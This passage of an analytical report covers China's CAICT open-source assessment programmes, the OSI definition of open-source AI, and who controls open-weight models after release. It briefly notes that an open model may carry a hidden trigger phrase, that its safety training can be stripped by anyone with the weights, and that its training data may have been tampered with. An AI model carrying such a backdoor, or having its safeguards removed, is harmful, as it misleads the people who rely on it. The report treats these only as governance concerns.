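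Pudong Development Bank is an example of CAICT's close relations with the organizations it assesses. The bank helped CAICT found the finance community, jointly ran its first secretariat and co-wrote the white paper for banks. It was then among the first financial institutions to receive a governance certificate and one of the first four members of the demonstration community. Technology companies' sponsorship pays for most of the finance community's work, and some of those companies sell software to banks. None of this shows that CAICT assessed the bank leniently. The bank may have joined these programs early because it already took open source seriously.

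The closest CAICT has come to a reply is Guo Xue's remark to Zhu that it is a neutral third party. CAICT has no product to favour, and it wrote the governance standard for users together with more than 30 financial institutions and technology companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the text. The certificate from the standards association adds less independence than it seems to, because CAICT's Li Wei chaired the association's open-source committee.

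Companies can also be assessed against standards other than CAICT's. One is ISO/IEC 5230, an international standard for managing open-source licences. According to OpenChain (2023), the project behind the standard, Alibaba Cloud, the American company Cloudera and a China Mobile subsidiary announced third-party conformance in April 2023. CAICT co-hosted the event where they announced it, so the academy evidently does not treat the standard as a rival. *信息技术 开源治理 第2部分* (2023), from the Chinese electronics standards association CESA, provides another model for assessing a company's open-source governance. These alternatives limit CAICT's power over companies, although a Chinese bank may still prefer an assessment from an academy that advises the government.

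The programme has continued to grow. The results announced in 2025 covered 141 companies in 14 categories, including governance, projects, communities, products and security compliance, according to Aikesheng Open Source Community. Searches found no CAICT page with these figures. The report of the 2025 results does not include the number of companies that applied and failed, which would be better evidence of how strict the programme is. In 2018, CAICT also gave only the number of suppliers that had passed.

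## Open-source large models, control and China's place in the world

He Baohong spoke about open source and AI at the OSCAR conference in Beijing on 10 November 2026. China.com's *开源无界 智创未来* (2026), a conference report in the style of a press release, names him as CAICT's chief engineer. According to the report, he said that in the age of AI, open source was doing more to bring together innovation resources from around the world, speed up technical change and build ecosystems. He said it was increasingly the "core paradigm" of innovation worldwide. He added that the meaning of open source was widening, its benefits were reaching more people, and collaboration on it was changing fast.

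The account includes none of his examples. "Widening" probably refers to the models, data and other material that developers now publish alongside code. Li Wei, who spoke at the same event, described open-source AI at the levels of computing, models, applications and data. He Baohong's term for widely shared benefits, 普惠, is common in Chinese policy writing and appears in the subtitle of *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief that urged officials to use open source to spread AI. His remarks are therefore close to official policy, but they reveal little about how he would weigh the benefits of open models against their risks.

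He also promised that CAICT would put research first, keep revising its assessments and work more closely with industry. This is his only known remark on the assessment programme. Searches found nothing by him on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable open-weight model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. They also found nothing by him on whether developers should open their models or keep them closed, offering them only as a service run on their own servers.

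### The ten observations of 2025

At the previous OSCAR conference, in 2025, the head of CAICT's cloud institute presented ten observations on the open-source industry. Aikesheng Open Source Community mentions only three of them: more code now comes from AI, open-source agents have begun to appear, and developers of large models need new forms of governance. Searches did not turn up the other seven.

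The speaker may have been He Baohong, but there is too little evidence to credit him with the observations. He Baohong headed the institute in September 2022 and was chief engineer of the academy by September 2026. Aikesheng's account mentions the institute's head and the chief engineer but names neither. By November 2026, Li Wei was running the institute with the rank of deputy director, which often means the top post has recently become vacant, so He Baohong may still have held it in 2025.

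The practical problems behind the three known observations are fairly clear, though the explanations here are not the speaker's. AI-generated code makes it easy to propose changes to a project, but a maintainer still has to read them. The generated code can also reproduce someone else's licensed code without the notice that the licence requires. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding a fault, rewriting the code and testing the result. An agent that chooses and installs components by itself can add unapproved software to a company's systems.

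Large models need new governance partly because CAICT's existing checks suit ordinary code. A scanner can recognise a component by matching files, but a file of weights contains no source code to match. Engineers can confirm that they downloaded the developer's official file, but this does not tell them what the model learned or whether it will behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase.

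He Baohong's colleagues took up similar themes in 2026. Li said that agents had become important participants in open source and that its value was moving from joint production to applications. This resembles He's 2022 claim that the main problem had moved from production to use. Guo Xue, who now heads the institute's department for open source and AI security, said that agents were taking over software production from people, and that companies were starting to sell results instead of products. Her 2025 article still described open source as a new mode of production. If agents produce much of the software, projects will need fewer programmers and more people who can judge code.

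### CAICT's AI cases and assessments

Searches found no CAICT collection devoted to open-source large models. The closest match is a wider collection of "Open Source +" cases, which CAICT and its partners announced at the 2025 conference. Companies could submit cases on AI, commercialisation, notable people, technical innovation, projects and security governance. A centre for selecting open-source AI projects was also launched at the conference. In 2026 CAICT invited entries for its OSCAR awards under two headings, "open source +" and "AI + software", and announced the results in November.

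Companies nominate themselves for these awards, so they have good reason to enter their successes. A bank can get ideas from these cases for using an open-weight model, but it cannot learn from them how often similar projects fail.

CAICT's new assessments may have more influence. In 2026 it extended the trusted open source programme from the software supply chain to what it calls the AI supply chain, and published results for four kinds of product:

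- AI agents for office work
- platforms on which companies build and manage agents
- agents that check the security of code
- coding assistants for companies

All four are products that companies build on top of a model. The assessments are named for what the products can do, not for how open the underlying model is or where it came from, though the detailed criteria may cover those points.

Buyers worry about where a model comes from. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (Jia, 2026) reports that John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 about a friend who chairs a bank. The friend is uneasy about open-source AI because the bank sometimes cannot establish a model's background. An assessment that required suppliers to name the model inside each product, its version and its licence would give the bank part of that background,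 but only the model's developer can provide the rest.

CAICT is also working on the software between models and chips. Chinese AI chips follow several designs, each with its own software, so a program written for one often needs rewriting for another. A company that is free to download any model may therefore still depend on a single chip maker to run it. In November 2026 CAICT set up an expert group on open-source AI infrastructure. It also began a joint project with the FlagOS open-source community to test how well data centres can combine different chips.

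### What a developer can open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published the first version of its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition starts from the freedoms that programmers already expect of software. OSI (2025), in slides for a Chinese open-source conference, traces these freedoms to a definition of free software from February 1986. So that people can exercise them with an AI system, the OSI definition requires the developer to provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

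| What the developer can publish | What others can do with it | Does the definition require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and train it further | Yes |
| Code | See and reuse the programs that prepared the data and trained and ran the model | Yes |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from and repeat the training | A detailed description, but not always the data |
| Training method | Apply the same techniques to a new model | Only as far as the code and the data description reveal it |

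The rule on data is a compromise, because a strict rule would exclude any model trained on data that may be illegal to publish, such as medical records. Critics reply that nobody can fully study a model without its data. The Chinese policy brief summarises the definition as complete code, public parameters and transparent data, and concludes that opening a model is far more complicated than opening software.

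Chinese journalists usually apply a looser test. Wu and colleagues explain open-sourcing a large model as releasing its weights and related code, and compare it to a restaurant posting its recipe at the door. CCTV's *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) also uses a restaurant comparison, but with the weights as the finished dish and the technical report and training methods as the recipe. CCTV's comparison is more accurate, because the weights alone do not reveal how the developer made the model.

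The programme's main example was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three of its training methods. CCTV does not mention any description of the training data. Without one, K3 is an open-weight model with an unusually well-documented method but does not meet OSI's definition. Feng Wen of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said at Wuzhen that companies now also share experimental data and engineering plans, which save others from repeating failed experiments.

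### Who controls a model after its release

A model's developer may be able to change or withdraw it, a user may be able to keep using it without the developer's consent, and a state may be able to give orders to both. How much control each has depends largely on whether the user has a copy of the weights or connects to the developer's service.

Kimi K3 was available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Within 48 hours of its launch, demand for the hosted service had nearly exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Moonshot could just as easily have closed the service for a commercial or political reason. A company that had downloaded the weights could have kept running the model in either case.

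That independence is expensive, because even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and running them at a useful speed takes a powerful server. Most users of a model this large will rent it from a hosting company. They still benefit from the open weights, because several companies can host the same model and customers can switch between them. Smaller models give users more freedom. Zhou Huarui, the founder of an aerospace software start-up, told 每日商报 in *何以开源？何以杭州？* (2026) that closed models were costly and hard to adapt to such a specialised field, whereas his team could retrain an open one.

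Publishing a model's weights shifts control from the developer to users. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, told the Wuzhen audience that a developer cannot withdraw a published model, or repair it online as the owner of a closed model can. The operator of a closed service can also screen requests and answers outside the model, while an open-weight model has to rely on its safety training, which anyone with the weights can try to remove. A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer would have to discover the breach and sue to enforce it.

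The best time for a developer to act is therefore before release. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, told the same audience that many companies already limit the abilities of the models they open. A developer could, for example, leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data. But a model that is generally good at programming might still work out some of what that material would have taught it.

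After a model is released, anyone with enough computing power can train a copy on the material the developer left out. Leaving it out still makes misuse harder and more expensive, because an attacker has to collect the material and pay for the training.

Some specialists propose sorting models by ability and restricting access to the strongest. Liu objected that developers may underestimate a model at release, since better training techniques could bring out abilities years later. Liu preferred to rely on laws and industry rules, but that answer is incomplete because laws are easier to enforce against companies than against an anonymous attacker with a copy of the weights. Gao pointed out that closed models carry risks too. Liu added that open models let more researchers study safety and can help defend against cyberattacks.

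Governments can control AI services more easily than copies of a model's weights. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to close its service or stop publishing new models, but it could not retrieve weights already downloaded to a server in Texas. The US government could forbid its contractors to use those weights, but it would have to check whether they complied.

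### China's position in 2026

China's industry ministry wants more of this influence abroad. Zhou reported that the programme Vice-Minister Xiong Jijun set out in June 2026 also encourages Chinese companies to help govern open source internationally, and offers support to leading foreign projects and developers who come to China. He Baohong's remark about gathering innovation resources from around the world fits this aim, though the account of his speech does not mention the programme.

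Chinese models have already spread widely. They accounted for 41% of downloads on the world's largest platform for open models, ahead of the United States, according to a spring 2026 report cited by CCTV. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, told the broadcaster that developers and companies around the world were now using Chinese models in practice. By November, total downloads had passed 10 billion, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！* (2026). Alibaba alone counted 4 billion downloads of Qwen and more than 330,000 models that others had derived from it. The derived models support Wei's claim better than the downloads do, because an automated system can download the same file thousands of times.

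An American company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model becomes partly dependent on China. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that the company runs itself, but the company relies on Chinese developers for the next version and cannot check the training data for signs of tampering.

China is in a similar position with software, where it depends on projects that others control. Wu Yanjun, director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Zhao that more Chinese programmers were contributing to open source without gaining much more say over its core projects (*学生变“导师” 1.2万余人主动参与“第二次高考”*, 2026). He calls important components that have no Chinese maintainers "dark spots". His institute runs a programme that pays students to work on such components with experienced mentors, and more than 12,000 students had taken part by 2025.

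China's open models also reach many foreign users through Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia planned to buy for $13 billion, according to 每日商报. Hugging Face could remove Chinese models if Washington required it. Users would keep their existing copies, and developers could turn to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, but foreign users would find new models harder to obtain.

Chinese companies may also choose to stop opening their best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for earning money from open weights and doubts that they will all last. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* asks whether Chinese open-source AI has a future. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) is more hopeful and points to gains for both the companies and the wider community, though Hugging Face has a business interest in open models. Gao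 said at Wuzhen that DeepSeek opens its models to speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence, and that closing them would protect a lead only for a while. A company short of money might still close its models to gain that temporary protection. It could not take back the models it had already published, but American and Chinese users would have to do without an open version of the next one.
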